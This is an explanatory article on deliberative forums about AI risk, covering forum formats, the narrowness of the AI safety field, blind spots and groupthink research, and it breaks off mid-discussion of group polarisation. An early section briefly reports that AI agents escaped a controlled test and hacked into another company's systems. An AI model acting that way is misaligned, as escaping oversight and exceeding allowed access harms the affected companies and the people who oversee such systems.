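# Community and deliberative forums on AI risk: what makes them work

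## What a deliberative forum on AI risk is

A deliberative forum on AI risk is an organised meeting, or series of meetings, where members of the public learn about the possible harms of artificial intelligence, exchange reasons and weigh options on a set question before reaching a judgement. Libraries, peace groups, universities, campaign coalitions, governments and AI companies now hold events on the subject, though many of these are not deliberative. Deliberative forums in general range from an hour or so in a library meeting room to weekend meetings of a hundred people over a year.

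AI risk covers harms that already happen, such as fraud, and harms that may never happen, such as the loss of human control over very capable systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes scams, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions range from invented facts to systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society and the economy, and include lost jobs and a decline in people's ability to think for themselves. The evidence is uneven, because researchers can document cyberattacks but rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for loss of control.

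In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Events later that year made the possibility a topic of ordinary conversation. Over the summer OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September a researcher at Anthropic, a rival developer, publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. By then, 69 per cent of Americans had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown, The Straits Times reported in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of American adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The L.A.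 Times reported in *At the epicenter of AI, San Francisco Bay residents take on the technology* (2026) that students and older people in Oakland, California, were teaching one another about AI, and that an 81-year-old resident wanted help getting Google's assistant off her devices.

Deliberation, broadly defined, is discussion in which people learn about a question, exchange reasons and weigh options before judging. *Eight Ways to Institutionalise Deliberative Democracy* (Chwalisz, 2021), an OECD guide for officials, adds that deliberators look for common ground. That requirement suits a group that must write recommendations together, but it would exclude meetings whose members finish by answering a questionnaire in private, so the broader definition fits practice better.

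A mini-public is a deliberative forum whose organisers choose the members by lottery, so that the group resembles a wider population. The lottery is called sortition, and organisers usually combine it with quotas for traits such as age, sex, education and region. As Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Clicks to Consensus*, members consider a policy question on behalf of everyone else. They learn about the question and discuss it at length before they draft joint recommendations.

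A civic group is a voluntary body such as a library association, congregation, union, service club or peace group. It exists before and after a forum, and its members joined for their own reasons. It can hold a deliberative forum, as one peace group did with its own inquiry into AI risk, but it cannot serve as a mini-public of its town because its members were not chosen by lot.

### The main formats

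Organisers of mini-publics have settled on a few designs. Česnulaitytė, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, compared 289 cases for the OECD and averaged their size and duration. Public authorities commissioned every one, and members met face to face for at least a day. The averages therefore leave out most of the deliberative polls that academics run as experiments. The last row below describes a single session at a public library in Hawaii.

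| Format | Members | Time in meetings | What members produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 days over 47 weeks | Detailed recommendations |
| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 days over 5 weeks | Recommendations |
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4 days over 2 weeks | Recommendations, with points of full agreement marked |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 days | Survey answers before and after |
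| Community discussion session (one case) | 12 | 60 to 90 minutes | Usually no formal document |

A citizens' assembly begins with a learning phase in which members hear from and question experts, interest groups and affected people. Members can ask for more witnesses, which is one reason the meetings are spread over months. Trained facilitators then lead the discussion of options and trade-offs, and the members vote on recommendations, often with a minority report for dissenters. British Columbia held the first citizens' assembly in 2004, on electoral reform. The Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018 dealt with abortion, climate change and three other subjects.

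A citizens' jury goes through the same phases faster. Ned Crosby developed it in the United States in 1971 for 12 to 24 people who meet on three to six consecutive days. Canadian and Australian organisers later enlarged the group to around 40 and spread the days over several weekends, because they thought people learn better with time between meetings.

The Danish Board of Technology introduced the consensus conference in 1987, and organisers have often used it for new technologies. Members spend a preparatory weekend on the subject and write questions for experts. They then question a panel of scientists, practitioners and policymakers, draft recommendations and present them to the panel and to politicians. The press and public can attend. In 1999, fourteen Australians met this way to discuss gene technology in food. They called for a government office to oversee labelling and for licence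 fees on the companies that sold it.

James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. A random sample of people answers a survey, discusses the subject in small moderated groups, questions experts in plenary sessions and answers the survey again. The result is the change in their answers. Participants draft nothing and cannot alter the process.

Community discussion sessions are much simpler. Often anyone may attend, and a moderator leads a discussion that ends the same day. *Introduction to Moderating for Deliberation* (2025), a training session from the National Issues Forums Institute, an American non-profit, divides such a forum into four stages. The moderator introduces the issue, and people say how it affects them or their families. The group then considers several approaches, discussing for each its benefits, its drawbacks and what people would have to give up for it. At the end,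 members review where they agreed, which trade-offs were hardest and who else they need to hear from. Throughout, the moderator avoids agreeing or disagreeing with anyone.

A forum's name is not a reliable guide to its format. Česnulaitytė counted five events that were called citizens' assemblies as juries instead, which left six assemblies in the whole collection. DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes the method, uses the term for juries, panels and councils as well, and so counts more than 600 in its *Assembling an Assembly Guide*. Anyone who reads that a "citizens' assembly" has met on AI should check how many people attended and for how many days.

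### What deliberation is not

Several common kinds of event resemble a deliberative forum but lack some part of it. At an information talk, people learn about a topic and may ask questions at the end, but they don't decide anything. At a campaign meeting, the organisers have already reached a conclusion and are looking for supporters. A single event can be both. *Colorado lawmaker, advocacy groups host artificial intelligence town hall* (CBS News, 2026) describes a February 2026 event in an Aurora coffee shop, where a former marketer of AI warned about the technology and a state legislator explained the bills she backed. The organisers hoped that better-informed people would support regulation.

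Debaters exchange reasons, but in Chwalisz's definition each of them wants to persuade others and win. The audience may weigh what it hears, but the debaters have not come to change their own minds. In an opinion poll, pollsters collect what people think now, however much or little they know, and the respondents don't exchange reasons.

Public consultation is harder to distinguish from deliberation, because officials often present it as a way of hearing the public. An authority invites views on a plan, and people send them in or speak at a town hall. Chwalisz calls this "opinion giving", because people can state their opinions without first learning anything or listening to anyone else. Chwalisz also thinks consultations tend to attract interest groups and people with a specific agenda. Consultation is still better for some purposes, such as finding a drafting error in a regulation, where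 three hundred expert letters would help a ministry more than a panel chosen by lottery.

Real events are messier than these categories, and some of the current ones on AI sit close to the line.

The "AI Reality Check" events are the first such case. Humans in Control's *AI Reality Check* listing invites neighbours to a short, plain-language presentation on what AI is, the risks it creates and "commonsense steps" to keep humans in control, with "real audience participation" and practical ways to act. Humans in Control (2026) describe themselves as a grassroots advocacy organisation that wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 American election, and they planned the presentations of 14 November 2026 as a "day of action" to "turn concern into action". They have already concluded that nobody should build AI that people cannot control, and they train volunteers to keep to their core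 messages. The events are campaign meetings that include an information talk. The organisers are open about this, and there is nothing improper in it. A neutral venue does not change the classification, even though one event was due to take place in the public library of Issaquah, Washington. In a deliberative forum, participants could reach a conclusion the organisers dislike and have it stand as the result of the meeting. Neighbours at an "AI Reality Check" can reject the proposed steps, but their rejection does not become the result of the meeting.

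A library event in Hawaii is harder to classify. Aiea Public Library's *Why AI is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation* (2026) was a Saturday session for twelve people, run in partnership with the AI Safety & Awareness Project, which has a programme of such sessions in libraries. Members watched a video presentation by Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, an advocate for what the library calls responsible AI development, and then had a facilitated group discussion about whether AI is truly "inevitable". The session therefore had a set question, some learning, and time for members to exchange reasons. But all of the prepared evidence came from one advocate, whose talk also gave the event its title. The organisers of an assembly would have invited speakers with other views, and a National Issues Forums moderator would have presented several approaches. The session was still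 deliberative, because members were free to disagree with Harris and had an hour to do so. It is a weak example, though, and how weak depends on whether the facilitator asked what the video had left out.

The last case is a comment period in which an agency invites written submissions on an AI rule and nobody meets. This is consultation because no commenter has to answer another, though some submissions may be better reasoned than anything said at a library meeting. Deliberation can still happen before or after comments are submitted. A union that spends three meetings working out its comment has deliberated before submitting it, and citizens' assemblies often call for public submissions and consider them alongside the expert evidence.

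### Three standards for saying that a forum works

People who praise a forum may mean different things, one of which is that its members judged the question better at the end than at the start. Signs of this include more accurate knowledge, attention to trade-offs and an ability to state the other side's reasons. Judgement is hard to measure on AI risk because most questions have no agreed answer to score against. A change of opinion proves little by itself, since people can move towards a mistake as easily as away from one.

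They may instead mean breadth, the range of people who took part, which organisers can check by comparing members with the population on age, schooling or income. That comparison can miss shared opinions, since twelve people of different ages and incomes may all have read the same book and reached the same view of it. They may also mean effect on people outside the forum, such as when officials change a policy, a company changes a product, newspapers report the findings, or neighbours talk about them. Uptake is the use that others make of a forum's conclusions.

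A forum can do well on one of these and badly on another. Marketplace, in *Only in San Francisco* (2026), described a picnic between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic where a couple of dozen people from start-ups, large technology firms, research non-profits and activist groups discussed how to slow AI development. A researcher called safety an engineering problem, and a protest organiser who wants a complete stop to advanced AI development flatly disagreed. The picnic had no set question or formal procedure. The discussion may well have sharpened the thinking of those present, but almost all of them already worked or campaigned on AI. A mini-public, by contrast, can have a varied membership and write a careful report that no official reads.

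A government can also follow a forum's recommendation without any proof that the recommendation was good. In 2017 the South Korean government convened 471 citizens for three days to decide whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They recommended resuming, and the government did. This is about the strongest kind of evidence that a forum affected a public decision, but it doesn't show whether resuming construction was wise.

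These goals conflict for a structural reason. In *Deliberation and new forms of governance*, Chwalisz describes Fishkin's trilemma, in which pursuing any two of political equality, mass participation and meaningful deliberation undermines the third. A referendum treats everyone equally and lets everyone take part, but most voters never discuss the question at length. A meeting of volunteers allows participation and discussion but over-represents the kind of person who volunteers. A random sample that meets for several weekends is fair and thoughtful but leaves out nearly the whole population. Fishkin argues only that all three are very hard to achieve at once, so a clever design may soften the conflict. World Wide Views, which runs national panels on the same day with the same videos, brought together around 10,000 people in 76 panels on climate and energy in 2015, but their discussions had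 less depth. Česnulaitytė regards such a short process as a snapshot of opinion, better suited to considering options already under negotiation than to producing detailed recommendations.

Breadth can mean how many people took part or how many kinds of people did, and organisers should distinguish the two. A hundred library sessions may reach thousands of people who all worry about AI already, while a single jury of 34 may include a retired welder, a nurse and a student who had never thought about the subject.

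### The argument for holding forums

Put as a chain of premises, the case for bringing the public together on AI risk runs as follows.

1. The discussion of AI risk is too narrow: too few kinds of people take part in it.
2. Like-minded groups make predictable errors, groupthink among them (the drift of a cohesive group into agreement without testing its view against alternatives).
3. Diverse membership corrects some of those errors.
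4. People without expertise can judge the questions well enough, if they have evidence and time.
5. The results reach people who were not present.

The argument for these forums is that diverse groups of ordinary people would improve judgement about AI risk, widen participation and affect public debate. These claims depend on different premises, so one can fail while another holds. If non-experts misjudge the questions, a varied membership adds new points of view but reduces accuracy. If the results aren't shared outside the forum, members may learn a great deal without affecting the wider debate.

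Worry about AI is not confined to specialists. In an Associated Press-NORC survey that the L.A. Times reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 thought it very or extremely important that the government keep it under human control. If the discussion of AI risk is narrow, it is because few people frame the questions and propose the answers. One respondent, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, worried most about the loss of jobs, including his own, and said he could do nothing to control what was coming. He is anxious about the same technology as the people at the San Francisco picnic, but he has no part in their conversation.

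Advocates state the middle step of the argument with great confidence. DemocracyNext presents as a principle that many diverse people make better decisions than more homogeneous groups. Chwalisz writes that cognitive diversity (difference in what people know and how they reason) matters more for developing successful ideas than the average ability of the group. This is a claim about groups in general, and experiments and real forums are needed to find out whether it applies to a question as technical as the control of AI agents. If it held everywhere, the premise about expertise would hardly need a separate defence.

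Chwalisz also cites research in which the echo-chamber effects that drive people to extremes did not appear under deliberative conditions, even among like-minded partisans. Advocates usually cite this finding in favour of forums, but it also casts some doubt on the argument from diversity. If balanced evidence, a facilitator and fair rules are enough to keep a like-minded group from becoming more extreme, they may account for much of the benefit that people credit to a mixed membership. A congregation or peace group could then run a sound inquiry on its own, and an organiser with a small budget might do better to pay for a facilitator than for choosing members by lottery.

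Deliberation suits some questions badly, whoever takes part. Chwalisz recommends it for dilemmas about values, problems with real trade-offs and long-term issues that elected politicians have reason to postpone, and AI risk includes many of each. Chwalisz considers it a poor fit for urgent decisions, matters of national security and yes-or-no questions. The last exclusion may be too strict, since the Korean reactor decision was close to a yes-or-no question. The other two are more serious for AI, where a security breach may call for a response within hours and governments may keep the relevant facts secret.

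Another argument for forums, which needs almost none of the five premises, is that people who will live with the consequences of AI have a claim to be heard on it, whether or not they judge better than specialists. Chwalisz counts this kind of civic respect among the benefits of deliberation, along with better policy. It is a good reason to widen participation even if diverse groups reason no better than uniform ones. But it doesn't support the claim that forums improve judgement, which needs evidence about how groups think.

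## Who takes part in the discussion of AI risk, and what they may miss

People who argue for forums do so because they think the discussion of AI risk is too narrow. They may mean that few people care about the subject, that officials and companies consult few kinds of people, or that those consulted ask few questions. Any of these can be true without the others. The public might worry a lot about AI while the government consults only the firms that build it, and a varied panel might spend all its time on a single question that somebody else wrote.

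### What a blind spot is

A blind spot is a relevant point that nobody in a group is likely to raise, because they either haven't come across it in their work or lives or aren't inclined to bring it up. Suppose a ministry asks a panel of engineers to review software that recovers overpaid welfare. The engineers will probably test how often it miscalculates. But they may never ask how a claimant who threw away old payslips could contest a repayment demand, because none of them has ever had to contest one.

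Researchers may recognize a topic and still not raise it if they have a reason to avoid it. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a critical article about the field, a former OpenAI employee says the company's review process affected which projects researchers were willing to take on, since few wanted to spend months on a paper the company might not clear.

Failing to raise a point is different from ignorance, bias or disagreement. If the engineers ask how many people received a wrong demand and don't know, they can telephone a caseworker outside the room who does. A biased panel has considered a point but given it too much or too little weight, and members who disagree have raised a point but judge it differently. Better evidence or longer discussion may help with bias or disagreement, but not with a point that nobody has brought up.

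Finding a group's blind spots requires comparing the points it raises with those a different group raises on the same question. The group can't list its own blind spots, since listing a point means raising it. An omission counts as a blind spot only if the point is relevant to the discussion. Cryptographers who meet to repair a protocol, for example, have no need to mention unemployment.

### How many people care

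Americans were receptive to concerns about AI risk early on. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That July, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same wording in a YouGov poll, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). But people can easily agree with a pollster without having thought about AI before or since.

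The evidence from 2026 is harder to dismiss, because some of it concerns how people voted. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, report an NBC News exit poll from the midterm elections in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In 46 of 47 local ballot measures, voters favoured restrictions on data centres. Hickok and Rotenberg also cite a Pew Research Center finding that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37 per cent in 2021. The exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, so some of those voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills. Even so, these figures and the Quinnipiac and Associated Press-NORC polls of the same year are strong evidence that worry about AI extends beyond a small circle.

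Evidence from other countries is more limited. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries, which found general concern about what AI might do to jobs, human autonomy, democracy and human rights.

### The people who framed the field

Researchers who study the harms of AI fall roughly into two camps. AI safety researchers work mainly on catastrophic misuse and systems that escape human control, while AI ethics researchers work mainly on discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms from existing systems. Critics who call the field narrow usually mean AI safety.

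*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) traces the AI safety community to the early 2000s. Its members shared an interest in existential risk, in longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices) and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. The paper examines four places where members meet and produce knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. It illustrates how people join with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at an AI company. By then one community has shaped the student's reading, career and choice of colleagues. This isn't sinister, but it selects for people who were persuaded by the founding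 ideas, and they carry those ideas into companies, universities and policy bodies. The paper's description of this culture doesn't show that the community's conclusions are wrong.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked on existential risk themselves, made a sharper objection in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the most influential approach to the subject builds contested moral assumptions into its definition of existential catastrophe, such as the idea that humanity ought to reach a technologically advanced future. Most people have never agreed to those assumptions. If Cremer and Kemp are right, the definition excludes some considerations before any research begins.

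The newest survey of who works in the field, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), is more than two years old, and the field has grown a great deal since. About 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act in line with human intentions, responded. Most were under 30, and 84 per cent were men. About 55 per cent described themselves as politically progressive to some extent, and four people as conservative. Almost everyone was recruited through a post on the forum LessWrong, so the sample probably over-represents the forum's regular readers.

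The respondents were less complacent than their critics suggest. They generally doubted that current research covers the plausible approaches to the problem, and more than 55 per cent wanted alignment research to become more multidisciplinary. They expected their colleagues to be lukewarm about that idea, which may help explain why this majority view had led to little change in practice.

Funding also comes from a small group. Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Researchers cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of them share offices and friends with the people who fund them.

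People in the field give practical reasons for keeping to themselves. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", so alignment researchers built their own forums and training programmes. Academic publishing is also slow, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. These are reasonable explanations for the separation, but Krueger also heard a more worrying one from researchers who avoid academic venues: "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." People who talk only to their colleagues will miss concerns that those colleagues are not in a position to raise.

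People inside the field have the same dispute. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk polled 59 attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers, for *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. The median attendee put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25 per cent. One commenter called the exercise an echo chamber, saying the organisers had invited people partly for their shared views, given them memos by central figures to read, polled them, and then presented the result as agreement among leaders. An organiser agreed that the event selected for people who worry about existential risk, but said that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos got priority and that attendees held a wide range of views. Their estimates did range from 5 to 95 per cent, which is good evidence of disagreement, but people who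 disagree about a probability can still all overlook the same consideration.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code under which researchers would document their methods and share their materials so that outsiders could challenge their claims. This should help outsiders catch mistakes, but it would help less with questions that no researcher thought to ask.

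Newcomers may already be diluting the founders' influence. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify every paper at three large machine-learning conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.3 per cent of the total in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. The study linked 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, but only 150 of 954 in 2026. Its list of organisations was incomplete, but the gap is too large for that to explain. The newcomers come from a wider range of institutions, though publishing at these conferences still takes technical training.

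Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly collaborate within their own field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Five per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two fields. Yet 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both, which suggests that many researchers know something of the other field's concerns without working with its members.

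### Who is heard in policy

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, organised nine "AI Insight Forums" where technology executives met senators. Neither the public nor the press could watch. That June, Hickok and Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy had written to Schumer asking him to open the meetings and hear from people harmed by badly designed AI systems. They now partly blame the secrecy for Congress's failure to pass AI laws. That is hard to establish, since Schumer blames Senate Republicans and bills fail for many reasons. Their complaint about the record is stronger, because the Senate has released no comprehensive account of the meetings and outsiders can't check which considerations anyone raised.

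Governments also invite comments from anybody who cares to write. Aaronson and Moreno compared three such consultations.

| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Openly released AI models | Responsible AI | National AI roadmap |
| Open for comment | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Comments | 326 | 510, of which 447 public | 73 |
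| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Individuals, 36% of public comments | Academics, 57.5% |
| Result | Report that did not show how comments influenced it | Interim response that linked concerns to measures | Final roadmap six days after closing, much like the draft |

Who replied matters more than how many did, because a few hundred replies from varied people could raise most of the relevant points. Aaronson and Moreno therefore put too much weight on the fact that fewer than 1 per cent of each population replied. In Colombia almost 80 per cent of respondents claimed expertise in education, research and innovation, and one of them reported trouble even finding the draft. The American figures look more open, but officials had publicised the call mainly through an official register and speeches at Washington think tanks, and then asked nine questions with 52 sub-questions. Aaronson and Moreno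 conclude that insiders replied. They may be right, but the evidence is limited because 81 of the 241 individuals were anonymous.

Australia made more effort. Officials held roundtables and a virtual town hall with 345 participants during a consultation of about two months. The consultation coincided with the report of a royal commission on Robodebt, a government scheme that had unlawfully used algorithms to reclaim welfare payments. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made people more willing to take part.

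Officials in the three countries handled the comments differently. In the United States, the head of the responsible agency said in a speech six days before the comment period closed that it had "listened to concerns", but did not say what they were. Aaronson and Moreno found that Colombia's final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and marked no changes, although the ministry had told them that its technical team had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones. Australian officials answered particular submissions, including one from Salesforce and one from an anonymous individual, and set up a temporary expert advisory group. Aaronson and Moreno judge that none of the three governments was responsive. Their own evidence makes this a harsh judgement of Australia, although an expert group is poorly suited to including people who aren't experts.

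The complaint that officials consult few kinds of people is by far the best supported of the three. The evidence for it is still a small sample, though, of three consultations and one series of Senate meetings, all from 2023 and 2024.

### Which questions get asked

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Part of this gap exists because Silva and Oduro instructed the models to classify research on harms to people and groups as ethics, so a paper mainly about discriminatory lending would count as ethics even if its authors called it safety research. The models also read only titles and abstracts.

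Silva and Oduro also found that 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated metrics, a result that depends less on the definitions. A researcher can learn a lot about a model by scoring its answers, but very little about what happens to a tenant or patient when someone acts on them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives a likely reason for such gaps. English-speaking men from a handful of countries dominate AI research, and some researchers argue that this makes the field prone to neglect many of the problems AI raises in India and other non-Western countries.

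Experts can assess a broad range of risks when given a broad list. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over several anonymous rounds. The five they rated most severe included false information and the concentration of power, and they judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. The list came from an earlier synthesis of 74 existing frameworks, so the exercise was a poor way to discover risks that earlier experts had missed.

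The best available test for blind spots is to compare researchers with the public. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares a summer 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers with a 2023 survey of the British public. Both groups picked the same three leading harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Next, the public chose worse customer service and the researchers chose reduced social interaction. When asked an open question about what worried them most, only 3 per cent of the researchers named existential risk. AI researchers as a whole are evidently a different population from the safety community that Ahmed and colleagues describe.

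The larger difference was over benefits. Some 36 per cent of the British public thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of researchers. Both groups had considered whether AI does any good, so this is disagreement, or perhaps bias on one side. It suggests that members of the public in a forum will more often challenge how specialists weigh a consideration than raise one that is new to them. The evidence can't settle this, because both groups chose harms from a prepared list, so any harm missing from the list could not show up as a difference between them.

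Data centres are the closest thing to a documented blind spot. Hickok and Rotenberg point out that the report that followed Schumer's closed forums mentions them once. Three years after the forums, 76 per cent of voters in the midterm exit poll opposed building a new data centre in their community, and towns were putting restrictions on the ballot. The participants may have discussed data centres at length in private, and in 2023 few people could have foreseen how strong local opposition would become. But residents near a proposed site would have had much more reason to raise the subject than the executives who took part, whose companies needed the buildings.

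## Groupthink and other errors that groups make

A group's blind spots depend on who its members are. Groups also make mistakes about things their members do know, because of who speaks first, what people choose to mention and how much they want to agree. People tend to use "groupthink" for at least four different errors: groupthink in its original sense, group polarisation, hidden profiles and information cascades. The case for forums on AI risk rests partly on the premise that like-minded groups make predictable errors, which is much truer of some of these four than of others.

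### Groupthink

In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis asked why President John F. Kennedy and his very able advisers approved the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He concluded that close-knit groups under stress fall into groupthink, in which the wish to agree overrides a realistic look at the alternatives. Janis thought that people in a close group feel freer to speak than people in a loose one, so fear of punishment explains little of this. They have fewer objections to make because they come to believe sincerely in whatever the leader or the majority proposes.

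Janis first named four conditions that make groupthink likely: a cohesive group, insulation from outsiders, a leader who promotes a preferred solution, and no methodical way of weighing options. He later added a shared ideology, high stress and low self-esteem, as Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, recounts. Groups in these conditions show up to eight symptoms, which Janis illustrated from American foreign policy:

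1. An illusion of invulnerability. When Admiral Kimmel heard in 1941 that the navy had lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers, he joked that they might be rounding Diamond Head in Hawaii. They were on their way to attack his base.
2. Rationalising away warnings. Some of President Johnson's advisers predicted that six weeks of bombing would bring North Vietnam to peace talks. When somebody asked what would happen if it didn't, the answer was four more weeks.
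3. Unquestioned belief in the group's own morality. Senator Fulbright, an outsider, told Kennedy's team of his misgivings about the Cuban invasion, and Kennedy moved to the next item without asking for reactions.
4. Stereotypes of opponents. Kennedy's advisers assumed that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force in one surprise attack.
5. Pressure on dissenters. Johnson greeted one doubter with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing."
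6. Self-censorship. The historian Arthur Schlesinger opposed the Cuban invasion in a memorandum, then asked only a few timid questions in the meetings.
7. An illusion of unanimity. Kennedy and his secretaries of state and defence held widely different assumptions about the invasion plan, and the discussions never brought this out.
8. Self-appointed "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the group. Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not pass on the objections of three officials.

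Such a group considers few options, often only two, seeks little expert advice and makes no plans for failure.

Janis compared four disasters (Pearl Harbor, the escalation of the Korean War, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam) with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. Essentially the same people handled the Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis, but Kennedy changed how they worked between the two. If Janis was right about these two cases, the difference in outcome was not due to who was in the group. His method was weak because he knew how each decision had turned out before he looked for symptoms of groupthink, and an investigator who starts from a disaster can find some pressure to agree and some members who kept quiet in almost any committee.

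Esser reviewed later studies that applied firmer methods to historical cases. Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored ten decisions against a description of ideal groupthink. They agreed with Janis on all seven cases he had analysed, but two others that he had suggested as likely examples did not fit. The urge to agree was strongly linked to faulty structure and procedures, but only weakly to cohesion. Clark McCauley reanalysed Janis's cases and found that the best predictors of groupthink were insulation, a leader promoting a solution, and members of similar background and outlook. This gives some support to the worry about like-minded groups, though it is based on only eight decisions. The jury that tried the car maker John DeLorean for drug trafficking is a useful case for forums of ordinary citizens. Most of Janis's conditions were present, but researchers found no symptoms of groupthink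 and credited the jury's methodical procedures.

Laboratory experiments have supported Janis's theory less well. In a study by Matie Flowers, groups of four discussed the problems of a troubled high school under leaders trained either to invite ideas or to direct the group. Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer facts from the case, but groups of friends did no worse than groups of strangers. Carrie Leana compared strangers with students who had worked together in class for 15 weeks and found that the classmates shared more information, the opposite of what the theory predicts. A pooled analysis of nine studies found no overall relation between cohesion and the quality of decisions, though it suggested that cohesion may do harm in large groups when it is based on members liking one another rather than on commitment to the task.

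Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, came closest to producing groupthink in a laboratory. They asked 60 groups of three students what to do about an assembly line where one ageing worker's tasks kept piling up. Half the groups wore name tags with a group name and spent five minutes listing what they had in common, while the others listed their differences. Some groups also worked in front of a video camera after hearing that recordings of poor discussions would be used in training classes. Coders scored the solutions from 1 to 7.

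Groups with both the group identity and the threat scored 2.39 on average, against 3.87 for threat alone and 3.4 for group identity alone. The low score for the combination fits groupthink, but groups with neither scored just as badly, at 2.32, and the symptoms did not follow the theory. Members of groups with an identity said they were more comfortable raising dissenting points, and the threatened groups were, if anything, less annoyed by disagreement. In a later experiment, groups under the same pressure did better if they had a ready excuse for failing. Turner and colleagues took this to mean that members were protecting a good image of their group rather than seeking harmony.

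Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink in 25 years. None supported the theory's whole sequence, from conditions to symptoms to bad decisions. Later work also gave the theory little support. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, cites an experiment by Won-Woo Park, published in 2000, that tested 23 of the theory's predictions. The results supported two and significantly contradicted seven. Aldag, a long-standing critic, also points out that Janis wanted practically all the symptoms present before anyone used the term, and meant it mainly for groups making decisions under severe stress, which is very different from a Saturday discussion in a library.

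The evidence supports a narrower version of the groupthink theory, in which a leader who announces a preference early tends to limit discussion and poor procedures seem to make things worse. In one experiment that Esser cites, groups that had to reach a unanimous decision chose worse than groups that could decide by majority. There is little evidence that friendship among members does harm, so a congregation or peace group that wants to discuss AI risk has more reason to worry about a chair who opens with the answer than about members who like one another. Calling a view groupthink also doesn't refute it. The attendees of the February 2026 summit on existential risk disagreed widely in their estimates, which is hard to reconcile with an illusion of unanimity, whatever else may have been wrong with that poll.

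### Group polarisation

In group polarisation, discussion moves a group to a more extreme version of the view most members already held. James Stoner first found this in 1961 in groups deciding how much risk to take, so researchers at first called it the "risky shift", according to a guide from EBSCO, a publisher of research databases. Discussion can also make a group more cautious.

Researchers have two main explanations for why groups polarise, and both may be right. The first is that members hear new arguments for the side they already favour. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes a group of three choosing between options A and B, where seven equally good points favour A and four favour B. Everyone knows four of the points for A and all four for B, and each member also knows one further point for A that the others don't. Each therefore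 starts with a slight preference for A, based on five points to four. If they share everything they know, each has seven points to four and a much firmer preference for A, so the group has polarised without anyone making a mistake.

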